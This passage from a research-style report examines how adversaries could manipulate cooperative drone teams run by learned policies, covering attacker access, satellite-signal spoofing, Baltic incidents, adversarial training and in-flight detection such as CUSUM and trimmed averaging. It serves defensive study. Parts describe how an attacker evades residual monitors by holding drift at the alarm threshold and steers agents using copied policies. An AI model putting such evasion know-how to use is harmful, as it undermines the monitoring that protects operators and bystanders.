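The attackers in the experiments had access that a real opponent may lack. Some practised against the team in its own simulator, some could read the agents' networks, and some controlled one of the agents from the start. The results apply outside the laboratory only to the extent that a real opponent could get the same access.

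### A ladder of access

| Access | What the adversary needs | Results that depend on it | Plausibility in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming everything | a strong enough transmitter | blocked messages, lost satellite positions | routine |
| Imitating a signal | the format of a signal that carries no authentication | false satellite positions | routine for civil satellite signals, hard for authenticated drone radio |
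| Watching the team | receivers, radar or cameras, and time | attacks timed for handovers, stand-ins trained on recordings | easy for movements and the timing of transmissions, hard for message content |
| Querying or copying the policies | a captured drone, its software or a good simulator | attacks that learn by practising, such as those of Gleave and colleagues or Chen and colleagues | possible after a capture, if the software still runs |
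| Knowing the policies completely | the numbers inside the networks | the finely tuned alterations of Lin, Zhu, Standen and their colleagues | possible through a capture, a leak or an insider |
| Controlling a member | a working drone with valid keys, or a hand in building it | misleading behaviour, false reports with valid signatures | hard |

The table is ordered only roughly by difficulty because it combines reach, the ability to change what a drone senses or hears, with knowledge of which change would do harm. A powerful transmitter has reach over hundreds of kilometres, but its operator may know nothing about the team. Engineers examining a captured drone may learn which changes would do harm but lack the reach to make them during a flight.

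Many of the most damaging published attacks need both knowledge of the victim's internals and control over its observations. Lin and colleagues used the internals of the victim's network and rewrote its observation. The adversary in Zongo and colleagues' model needs an internal value estimate and separate control over every number in an aircraft's traffic picture, which nobody can get with a radio transmitter alone.

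An adversary who knows the target well can partly make up for a limited ability to interfere with it. Yao and colleagues needed only a small error in one drone's position because they knew the mission in detail.

An adversary who watches a drone team also sees less in the field than in the papers. Wu, Ye and colleagues had complete recordings of the agents, including their observations. A listener on the ground who faces encrypted traffic may still recognise a handover from its timing, but can't use that traffic to train stand-ins for the agents.

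### What a captured drone gives away

Drone capture is a normal part of conflict. For example, Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. How much an adversary can learn from a captured drone depends on whether its memory is encrypted and whether the drone erases that memory. If all the drones in a team run copies of one network, as trained teams often do, an adversary who can read one drone's memory has the network that every drone uses.

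Designs and flight records also spread without capture, because companies sell them and allies share them. In July 2026, РБК-Україна's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* (2026) reported a deal to use Ukrainian drones' experience to help train AI for the United States. Swarmer, the Ukrainian company involved, makes software for coordinating drones. Each additional organization that holds such data could also leak it.

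The adversary's copy of the policy need not be exact. In the linear example used earlier, an attack's effect is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the disturbance and the policy's weights. An adversary with an old or imitated copy pushes in the direction of that copy's weights. If those weights are 60 degrees from the true ones, the attack keeps half its strength. With 96 inputs, that makes it about 4.9 times as effective as typical random noise of the same size, compared with 9.8 times for an exact copy. At 78 degrees, it is about twice as effective as the noise.

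Real networks are not linear, and a retrained policy may differ from its predecessor in ways a single angle does not describe. Still, Chen and colleagues steered agents by using stand-in networks that only imitated them, so a rough copy can be enough for an attack. Changing a policy after a drone is lost probably weakens an attack more often than it stops it.

### Counterfeit satellite signals

Opponents manipulate satellite navigation more openly than any other input. The signals come from more than 20,000 km away and arrive very weak, so a much closer transmitter can override them. An expert quoted by The Insider concludes that this takes no exceptional technology.

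Experimenters have known for over a decade that false signals can manipulate a single drone. In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin led by Todd Humphreys misled a small hovering helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The false signals made the drone appear to drift upwards. Its flight controller responded correctly to the false altitude by ordering a descent, and a safety pilot had to step in.

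Misleading a whole team is harder than misleading one drone, because counterfeit satellite signals sent from a single antenna give every drone that accepts them the same position. A receiver calculates its position from the differences between the arrival times of several satellites' signals. Counterfeit signals from one antenna all travel the same path to a given receiver, so these differences are the same wherever the receiver is.

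In the woodland search, all five drones would appear to be at one point, and the first exchange of positions would reveal the attack. An adversary would need a separate signal for each drone to shift all five by 60 m each, whether in the same direction or in alternating directions.

However, the drones' maps can conflict without such precision, even if nobody planned it. If hills shield two of the five drones from the false signal, those two still estimate their positions correctly while the other three don't.

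### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukraine increasingly used long-range drones against Russian ports on the Baltic Sea, and some ended up in NATO countries. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* lists several cases from March, including a drone that crashed in Lithuania and another that hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 7 May, three drones crossed into Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage site 40 km from the border, damaging empty tanks.

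On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. The next day, another drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters and closed the airport (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). Most of the stray drones did no damage.

Ukraine and the Baltic governments blame Russian interference with satellite navigation. The most specific figures come from the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, who said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) that Russia had 3 spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave in early 2025 and 36 by late May 2026, with a range of up to 450 km. He did not explain how Lithuania had measured the range, and Moscow has frequently denied such accusations. But in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, online bus timetables, which track the buses by GPS, stop working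 when interference peaks.

Officials disagree about whether Russia aimed the drones at its neighbours. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has intelligence that the diversions are deliberate, while a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation into how Russia causes them was still under way (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). A senior Swedish military source said in the same article that strays also end up there because Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the Baltic border, where Russia would hesitate to shoot, though Ukraine denies this.

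Estonia's defence minister said that the drone of 19 May had probably been jammed and was not directed at his country, according to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung also treats the stray drones as a side effect of Russia's defence against drone attacks. Spoofing can steer a drone to a chosen place, but jamming only cuts off its position signal, and where it goes then depends largely on its other instruments. Both can send a drone off course, so a stray drone alone does not show which was used.

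A drone may also have misidentified its target in Latvia. In Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*, the head of the Latvian army's centre for autonomous systems notes that long-range drones carry early forms of AI that search for pre-programmed targets. He thinks a drone may have mistaken Latvian oil tanks for similar ones in Russia, though Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of this. If he is right, interference with one input made the drone depend on its camera, and it then misidentified the tanks even though no one had attacked the camera.

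Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on the night before 11 November. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that, later that month, interference made a Finnair flight break off its approach to the Finnish city of Kuopio and land from another direction. Katola also describes a wave of jamming over Stockholm whose source is disputed even though the signal was strong. A Danish naval officer attributes it mostly to Russia, and an analyst attributes it to a ship with its tracker switched off.

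### How autonomous are the teams in use?

The Baltic cases involve false or missing positions, and none of the reports describes the drones as coordinating with each other. Coordinated teams are in use in Ukraine, but most are small and leave important decisions to people.

Swarmer's software is the best-known example. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. An operator sets the search area and orders the attack once the team has found a target. One drone scouts and plots the route. The others decide when and in what order to strike, and adapt if a battery runs low. By then, one unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, and tests had involved up to 25.

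A year later, Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, reported that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help to develop the software, so they have an interest in the figure. Their figure also seems to conflict with what Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan (2026) in July 2026. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, he said that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven yet".

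Much of the contradiction comes from different definitions. Pavlenko means software that coordinates a strike by many drones without an operator. Fink and Westlake count every mission the software supported and don't say how many involved several drones. In the missions they describe, a person confirms the target.

Other observers' views are closer to Pavlenko's. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* reports that in current practice one operator directs several machines, and that swarms have not played a meaningful part in the fighting in Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm from a salvo, in which many drones follow pre-programmed routes at the same time. It classes Russia's mass attacks as salvos and finds elements of real swarm behaviour, on a small scale, in Swarmer's teams.

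Drones attacking as a team may have little to decide among themselves. InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in the US state of Maryland in which five quadcopters from the company Auterion approached an old tank. The operator marked five points on the picture from the lead drone's camera, one for each drone. The drones then flew the last 200 m on their own and hit the tank one after another with chalk instead of explosives. An opponent could have confused the drones' cameras, but the operator had already assigned the targets, so the drones did not need to agree on them.

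### Trials of teams that react to electronic warfare

Newer systems leave more decisions to the aircraft. On 16 July 2026, the American defence company L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI, which makes the flight software Hivemind. Uncrewed aircraft detected unknown radio-frequency threats, analysed them and shared the data through L3Harris's DiSCO network. Hivemind then sent the aircraft that followed through a safe zone without human input. The companies had simulated this in February.

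In November, Hivemind also flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighter jets. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the drones flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

Of these events, the July test is the most relevant to manipulation, because what one aircraft senses changes where others fly. The announcement does not give the number of aircraft or a success rate, and it does not mention any attempt to mislead the system with false threats. It supports the claim that such a team can react to real signals, but it does not address the harder question of how the team would react to planted ones.

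In none of these events did an opponent visibly exploit a team's learned coordination. The closest physical example is still the work with small wheeled robots. The one coordination failure reported from Ukraine happened without an adversary, when Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because an army that lost drones this way would have reason to keep it secret and might attribute the losses to ordinary jamming.

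### Is coordination worth attacking?

A sceptic can argue that no sensible opponent would bother with such manipulation when simpler attacks are available. Jamming requires no knowledge of the drones' software, works on many makes at once and shows its effect quickly. Shooting down one drone of three removes a third of the team for certain. Decoys are cheap, and Militarnyi describes how Russia mixes them with armed drones so that Ukraine's air defences waste ammunition on aircraft without warheads. If an operator picks the targets while the drones follow simple rules, there is also little learned coordination to exploit.

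Most of this seems right for the teams flying in Ukraine today. The point about simple rules is the weakest, since Yao and colleagues crashed simulated drones that followed written rules and used no learned behavior. But such an attack requires more knowledge than jamming does.

Armed forces adopt autonomy because jamming works. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of cargo drones that fly to a designated point without GPS. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that keep the drones apart, and a person takes over only for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Swarmer's drones coordinate over short distances, which makes their links harder to disrupt.

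Drones that navigate without GPS still depend on outside information. The ministry calls its drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, but by its own account they keep their bearings through secure communications, so they still need a radio link. Other drones navigate by camera and depend on image recognition. As jamming becomes less effective, an opponent has more reason to target these remaining inputs. From the developers' side, Fink and Westlake argue that autonomy does not compensate for unreliable information and can speed up its consequences.

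Decoys, which are on the sceptic's list, already count as manipulation. A decoy that leads a radar operator to waste a missile also gives a false observation to a drone team that chooses its own routes from what it senses, at no extra cost to the opponent. A transmitter that resembles an air-defence radar might make a team like the one in the L3Harris test avoid a safe route, even if the transmitter's builder had never seen the team's software. Attacks on the lower rungs of the ladder could therefore become common as soon as such teams do.

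Attacks that need a copy of the policy are more speculative, and whether they are worth the effort depends largely on how many drones use the same policy. Studying a captured drone may take months, which makes no sense against a single team of three. If thousands of drones share the policy, an attacker could use the results of one study against all of them until the maker changes the policy.

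## Can training make a team withstand manipulation?

In *adversarial training*, a drone maker attacks its own policy in a simulator so that the drones learn to cope with attacks before they fly.

Ordinary training looks for the joint policy π with the highest return J when nobody interferes. Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best in its worst case:

max over π of min over u in U of J(π, u),

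where U is the set of disturbances u that the perturbation budget allows. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a realistic team, so a program that searches for harmful disturbances, the attacker, stands in for it.

In the woodland search, one round of training could go like this:

1. The simulator places the lost walker and starts the five drones.
2. The attacker picks a false position for each drone, at most 60 m to the left or right of the true one.
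3. The drones act on the false positions, while the simulator keeps track of the true ones.
4. The simulator calculates the reward from what really happened.
5. The learning algorithm changes the drones' policy to make high returns more likely. It may also change the attacker to make them less likely, or leave the attacker as it is.

After many rounds, the drones might learn to search beyond the edges of their strips. A drone whose position may be off by up to 60 m either way has to search a width of 220 m to be sure of covering its 100 m strip. That takes eight passes instead of four, which uses almost the whole battery and leaves nothing for a handover. Training against too large a budget can therefore produce a team that withstands false positions but can't replace a lost drone.

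### The attacker decides what the team learns

Lee and colleagues trained teams against their Wolfpack attack, which disturbs one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it. Under this attack, the trained teams won an average of 93.4 per cent of the time across six StarCraft battles, compared with 39.4 per cent for ordinary teams. In replays, agents that were not under attack moved up to protect those that were.

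Teams that practised only with random agents taking random actions won 63.5 per cent of the time under the Wolfpack attack. Teams trained with four more elaborate methods won slightly less often, with the best reaching 59.1 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from practising with unreliable teammates.

Training against the most damaging attacker was also not always best. Teams became more robust when the first victim was picked at random than when it was picked to cause the most harm, probably because they met more varied situations. They also learned less when attacks always came at the same few critical moments than when some came at other times. With eight marines, attacking three helpers at once worked best, while attacking four made learning deteriorate.

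Lee and colleagues later trained teams against their interaction-breaking attack, which hides two groups of agents from each other and replaces some actions. The program draws the groups at random at the start of each episode and measures the link between them by mutual information:

I(o₁′, a₁ ; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′ ; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁ ; a₂ | τ).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' actions, o₁′ is what group 1 observes next, and τ is the history so far. The first term on the right measures how much group 2's actions affect what group 1 observes next, and the second measures how strongly the two groups' actions are correlated.

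The attack reduces the first term by setting the most informative inputs to zero. If group 1 is a single marine in a team of eight, this hides 35 of the 80 numbers in its observation, mostly those that describe its teammates. The replaced actions reduce the second term. Once the team wins at least 80 per cent of its battles, the program gradually replaces actions more often.

The table gives win rates averaged over the same six battles. The "small false observations" are slight changes to one agent's inputs, calculated from its network.

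| Trained against | No attack | Small false observations | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One member missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 74% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Small false observations | 97% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| Wolfpack | 98% | 89% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| Interaction-breaking | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Each method worked best against the attack used in its training. Interaction-breaking training carried over best to other attacks, although Wolfpack-trained teams did better against the Wolfpack attack in four of the six battles.

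The last column is the most relevant to drones because it needs no assumptions about how an attacker gets into the software. With one of eight marines missing, teams with interaction-breaking training won 87.0 per cent of battles, Wolfpack-trained teams 25.4 per cent and ordinary teams 13.3 per cent. An agent that has often fought without seeing half its team has already practised for a similar situation. But a team of three marines that lost one still won only 25 per cent of battles.

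These results also change the interpretation of the earlier StarCraft attacks, which deprived a team of one fighter's help. An ordinary team of five lost every battle it started with four members, because it had never learned to fight with that number. After interaction-breaking training, a team of four won 81.7 per cent of the same battles.

### Learning whom to doubt

None of these methods trains agents to work out which teammate is hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained teams in which any member might be compromised. In each episode, an attacker controls one agent from beginning to end. The others don't know which, but each has a second network that estimates it from the agent's own history. The team then looks for

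max over π of Σ p(θ | h) · min over attackers of V(θ),

where the sum runs over the possible cases θ (which agent, if any, is hostile), p(θ | h) is the estimated probability of each case given the history h, and V(θ) is the expected return in that case.

Earlier methods used fixed probabilities, so every teammate stayed equally suspect. In the woodland search, a drone using such a method would have to recheck a small part of every neighbour's strip, whereas one that updates its suspicions could concentrate on the strip of a neighbour that had been circling.

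Li and colleagues tested their teams in a simple game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. They froze each trained policy, then trained a new attacker against it for each agent the attacker could control. The teams came close to the highest reward possible under attack and did about as well as teams that were told who was hostile. When the agents' suspicions about who was hostile were fixed, two marines sometimes retreated because the hostile one seemed to be coming to help, which left a wounded teammate exposed.

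The teams also coped with false observations, which they had not met in training. Li and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm only by changing an action, and the teams had practised against harmful actions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from three small tasks. In the 82,620 experiments described earlier, robustness did not carry over well between observations and actions.

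The estimates depend on evidence, and a hostile drone that behaves perfectly until one decisive handover gives its teammates none before then. Li and colleagues proved that updating suspicions is at least as good as keeping them fixed, but the proof holds only as the number of steps grows without limit. The training also assumes a single attacker, so it does not cover two hostile drones that vouch for each other.

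### Practising with lost messages

Training with random message loss is much simpler, because the simulator does not have to include an attacker. In *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), 25 simulated drones have to reach a target protected by air-defence sites, interceptors and jammers. A mission succeeds if at least 30 per cent of the original team is at the target at the same time. During training, each radio link can fail at random at each step, with a probability that rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

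The table shows how often missions succeeded when links failed at different rates in the tests, averaged over five training runs.

| Control method | No random loss | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27% | 23% | 28% | 35% |
| Training with random loss | 35% | 40% | 50% | 62% |
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training with lost messages gave the best results of any learned method, and the team did better as more links failed. A second set of five runs showed the same pattern, with success rising from 71 to 89 per cent. But results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in the first set. The hand-written rules, which steer each drone towards the target and away from threats and teammates, never failed.

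Jiang suspects that the training helped partly by accident, by making each drone more decisive on its own. The training schedule may be another reason. The loss rate reached 60 per cent a third of the way through training and stayed there, so a test without random loss least resembled what the drones had practised. The drones also received the current loss rate as an input, which a real drone would have to estimate.

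Training with random message loss rarely exposes a team to a lasting split. Suppose three links connect two halves of a team. At a loss rate of 60 per cent, all three fail together in about 22 per cent of steps, but they fail together for ten steps in a row only about once in 4.5 million tries. An opponent who recognised the three links would try to cause a lasting split. Jiang's simulated jammers block links for longer, but they stay in one place and don't choose what to block. The drones also never practised with false messages.

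### Should the attacker keep learning?

A team soon gets used to a fixed attacker, so many methods train the attacker too. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual approach, which alternates between training the controller against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed controller. The Byzantine training updates both sides but lets the attacker learn faster, so that the team always faces a near-optimal attacker.

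Training can also fail when the attacker changes along with the policy. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four agents to navigate around one another on an 8-by-8 grid. The agents share a network, and an attacker slightly alters what each one observes. When the attacker used the current version of the network to calculate these alterations, the policy became almost deterministic within a few iterations and stopped exploring. Ahmed therefore calculated them from a frozen copy of an ordinary policy, much as Zongo and colleagues used a frozen critic.

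Training against the frozen attacker raised the share of agents that reached their goals under the worst of 21 attack settings from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent. A second stage of training, which rewards the policy for keeping to the same action when random noise is added to its observations, raised this to 77.5 per cent. Without an attack, 95.8 per cent of agents reached their goals with the ordinary policy, 96.7 per cent after the first stage and 95.0 per cent after the second.

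The test attacks used the internals of the defended policy itself, so the frozen copy did not make them artificially easy to withstand. But they were designed only to change each agent's action, whereas Lin and colleagues aimed for the most harmful action.

Jiang compared a team trained against a fixed opponent with one trained in *self-play*, where both sides keep learning from each other. When a new opponent was trained to beat each finished team, neither team was clearly easier to exploit. This is weak evidence about self-play, because the self-play team completed at most 1 per cent of its missions. That team also had to follow mission priorities that changed from episode to episode, and a team trained without self-play that also had to do this failed almost as often.

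An earlier version of the comparison showed a tenfold advantage for self-play, but under its reward both teams had learned to stay away from the target. The advantage disappeared when Jiang corrected the reward. A team that does not attempt its task can look robust, so a robustness score means little without the team's mission completion rate.

### Switching between policies

A maker can also load several robust policies and let the drone choose between them. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, did this for a single simulated drone that has to avoid moving obstacles, which could be other aircraft. They trained four policies with an attacker partly in control,

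action = (1 − α) · drone's choice + α · attacker's choice,

with α between 0.1 and 0.4, and added an ordinary policy as a fifth option. No single policy coped best at every attack strength. The one with α = 0.3 was usually the least affected, but at one strength the one with α = 0.2 did better.

To choose a policy, the program records how well each one has performed and favours those that are probably best, while still trying the others. Older results count for less, so the program can adapt when the attack changes. Under strong attacks on its observations, the switching drone earned about 50 per cent more reward than drones with other kinds of robust training. It also flew about 5 per cent more paths without a conflict than a drone with ordinary adversarial training, though the number of conflicts varied more. It earned the highest reward under spoofing too, but the false signal shifted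 its position by only about 0.05 units, compared with a safety radius of 1.5.

A policy counts as coping well if its estimate of future reward is nearly the same for the true observation and the false one. Panda and Guo prepared the switching program in the simulator, where both observations were available. A drone under attack has no true observation to compare with the false one, so the experiment does not show how well a drone could judge its policies in flight.

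They leave teams to future work, and switching policies would be harder in a team. If each drone switched based on its own evidence, one might expect its neighbour to pass on the left after the neighbour had switched to a policy that passes on the right. The drones could agree on each switch by radio, but the adversary might be blocking those messages.

### New attackers and real aircraft

An adversary can study the finished policy before designing its attack, but few of these experiments give the attacker that advantage. In both studies by Lee and colleagues, the "unseen" attackers use methods the researchers already had, with new random seeds. Wolfpack-trained teams won 92 per cent of the time against Wolfpack attackers with new seeds, but only 14 per cent of the time against the interaction-breaking attack, which appeared a year later.

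Li and colleagues' teams withstood attackers trained on their finished policies, but other defences did not hold. A new blocker beat Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, and Chen and colleagues' attack still defeated most teams that had trained against a variety of attackers. Retraining after each new attack therefore helps, but the developer needs to find the attack before an opponent uses it.

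Training against manipulation seems to do little harm to undisturbed performance in these experiments. Teams that trained against an attacker tailored to their own policy showed the clearest loss, winning 92.5 per cent of undisturbed battles compared with 98.7 per cent for ordinary teams. Interaction-breaking training even raised the average undisturbed win rate from 54 to 69 per cent in a version of StarCraft with random units and starting positions. But teams in these games have no battery to save, whereas in the woodland search the wider passes would use up the team's battery reserve on every flight.

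The protection may carry over only partly to other settings. Under the interaction-breaking attack, the specially trained teams kept about 64 per cent of their undisturbed win rate in the same randomised battles, compared with 87 per cent in the six fixed battles. Moving from a game to real aircraft is a far larger change, and none of these teams was tested outside the simulator.

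## Can a team detect and exclude false information in flight?

Most adversarial training teaches drones to cope with false information but not to identify it. To identify it in flight, a drone must compare the information with something else. It can compare its instrument readings with one another, a message with what it expected to hear, several messages with each other, or a teammate's actions with those of a healthy drone. A comparison fails if the adversary has corrupted both sides in the same way.

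### A drone's instruments against each other

A drone can estimate its own movement without satellites. Inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, and a camera can track the ground below. The *residual* is the difference between this estimate and the movement shown by the satellite positions. Without an attack, the residual varies around zero.

The slow drift described earlier added 0.5 m per update, far below an alarm threshold of 3 m. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the failure to detect such drift as a general weakness of residual tests.

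A running sum of the residuals catches much of what a single-step threshold misses. The usual version, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), starts at zero and adds each new residual r, minus an allowance b for ordinary error:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + r − b).

The drone raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. A second sum covers errors in the opposite direction.

Suppose the residuals normally vary by about 0.5 m, independently from one second to the next, and b is 0.25 m and τ is 5 m. A drift of 0.5 m per update raises S by 0.25 m per second on average. The alarm comes after about 20 seconds, when the position is off by 10 m rather than 60 m.

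The sum also limits every other pattern of attack, because the residuals of t updates can add up to at most τ + bt, here 5 + 0.25t metres, without raising an alarm. According to *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020), the most damaging strategy is to hold the sum at its threshold. An adversary who knew the drone's estimates exactly could reach an error of 60 m this way in about 220 seconds. Against the single-step test, the same adversary could add almost 3 m per update and reach that error in just over 20 seconds.

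An adversary who can't see the estimates must allow for noise and go more slowly. At 0.1 m per update, displacing a drone by 60 m takes ten minutes of a 14-minute sweep, and the drone would still raise an alarm in roughly one attempt in eight. To displace all five drones in alternating directions, the adversary must get past five such tests, with only about a one-in-two chance of success.

Smaller values of b and τ would catch slower drifts but cause more false alarms. Even with the values above, the five drones would raise a false alarm in about one mission in eight. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to tune the sum for a chosen false alarm rate and calculate how much harm an undetected attacker can still do.

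The test assumes the inertial and visual estimates are sound. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) points out that inertial estimates drift over time and visual ones need recognisable features, which an even forest canopy may not have. If the inertial estimate drifts steadily in one direction, engineers have to raise b, which lets the adversary introduce larger errors without being detected.

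A drone trained with reinforcement learning can also monitor its critic's estimate of future reward for sudden changes. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) reports experiments with a single drone in which this method caught slow spoofing with fewer misses and fewer false alarms than several other detectors, including one closely related to CUSUM.

### Messages against expectation

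A receiver can also learn what normal messages look like. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early two-stage filter of this kind. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second network replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. Both learn from examples with known answers.

In a simple traffic task, a trained attacker lowered the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, and the filter raised it to 96.4 per cent. In a harder version, the results varied too much for a clear conclusion. In a hunting game for three agents, the attack cut the team's return by 33 to 40 per cent, and the filter restored most of it. But when Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train against it, the return fell again by about 20 to 30 per cent. Training the filter against a growing collection of attackers raised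 its expected return by only 2 to 11 per cent, depending on the task.

More recent filters need no examples of attacks. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025) add such a filter to a trained policy without retraining it. Their three simulated drones fly in a V. The filter first records 100 undisturbed flights and learns, among other things, how much the reported values change from one step to the next. In later flights, it flags data that differ too much from even the closest match in the recordings and replaces them with an average of recent values.

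The filter detected false messages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999, but reduced the error in the formation by only 6.8 per cent. The reduction was 9.5 per cent for random noise, 6.8 per cent for a constant offset and 3.8 per cent for messages frozen at an old value. One likely reason is that detecting a false position does not reveal the true one, and an average of past positions lags behind a moving drone. Rudzītis and Chiumento did not test an adversary who imitates normal messages.

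The filter treats the most unusual 5 per cent of normal data as suspect. In the woodland search, a filter with that setting might reject 450 of the 9,000 genuine position reports in a mission, which would do little harm. But battery reports are rare, so a filter that has learned from routine traffic may reject one that a handover depends on.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, avoid the choice between accepting and rejecting. Each agent judges a message against its own observations and history, and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1. The scores for the possible actions are then

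v = v₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ,

where v₀ holds the scores from the agent's own information and vⱼ holds those suggested by message j. If a message places the target where the agent has already searched and found nothing, it gets a low weight. Yu and colleagues prefer weights because a message usually contains something the receiver does not know, so the receiver cannot be sure whether to trust it completely. For the same reason, the method is least reliable for the messages that a drone needs most.

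### Messages against each other

If several teammates report on the same thing, a drone can compare their reports without knowing what to expect. For numbers such as altitudes, the standard method is trimmed averaging, known as W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed it for teams in which each member hears only its neighbours. In every round, each drone discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below its own. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the rest with its own value.

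The four honest drones are at 100, 102, 104 and 106 m, the compromised one always reports 150 m, and F = 1. The drone at 102 m receives 100, 104, 106 and 150. It discards 100 and 150, then averages its own 102 with the remaining 104 and 106, which gives 104 m.

| Round | Ordinary averaging (m) | Trimmed averaging (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 100, 102, 104, 106 |
| 1 | 112.4 for all four | 103, 104, 104, 104 |
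| 2 | 119.9 for all four | 103.75, 104, 104, 104 |
| 10 | 145.0 for all four | 104 for all four |

The honest drones can never leave the range from 100 to 106 m. If a false value above a drone's own survives the trimming, the drone must have discarded F values at least as high. If no more than F of its neighbours lie, at least one of these F + 1 values is honest, so the surviving false value is no higher than an honest one. The same argument applies to false values below the drone's own. The liar can still influence where in the range the team settles, here at 104 m instead of the honest average of 103 m.

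Sending different false values to different drones does little more harm. If the compromised drone reports 150 m to the lower two drones and 50 m to the upper two, the pairs are 67 cm apart after two rounds, and the gap keeps shrinking. Under ordinary averaging, such reports left the pairs 20 m apart.

Staying in the safe range depends only on the number of drones sending false values, but reaching agreement also depends on how the drones are connected. Suppose a team of 20 has two halves, and each drone receives values from the nine others in its own half and one drone in the other half. An opponent would have to remove ten drones to split this network. But if one half starts at 100 m and the other at 110 m, the halves never agree, even when no drone sends false values. Each drone receives exactly one value from the other half, discards it as extreme, and stays where it is.

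LeBlanc and colleagues therefore replaced connectivity with a stricter property, robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Trimmed averaging is guaranteed to reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest drone has more than F lying neighbours. Five drones that all hear one another form a 3-robust network, which is just enough to tolerate one liar. If two links with no drone in common fail, the network is no longer 3-robust, although every drone still hears at least three others.

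Some newer algorithms place weaker requirements on the network. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) builds on versions that relax the requirement by sending messages through several relays. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) addresses networks that may not be robust enough for the whole team to agree, and guarantees agreement for only part of the team.

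Positions need more care than altitudes because they have more than one coordinate. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) explains that trimming each coordinate separately keeps the result inside a box around the honest values. If the honest drones propose meeting points along a diagonal path, the result may fall in a corner of that box, far from the path and inside an obstacle.

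### Votes on a decision

Drones can't settle a handover by averaging, because a drone either takes over the strip or leaves it. Under the two-thirds rule for Byzantine members, a team with f liars needs more than 3f members if messages are unsigned, so three drones with one liar are too few. If drone 2 tells drone 1 that it will take the strip, and drone 4 claims that drone 2 told it the opposite, drone 1 can't determine which one is lying.

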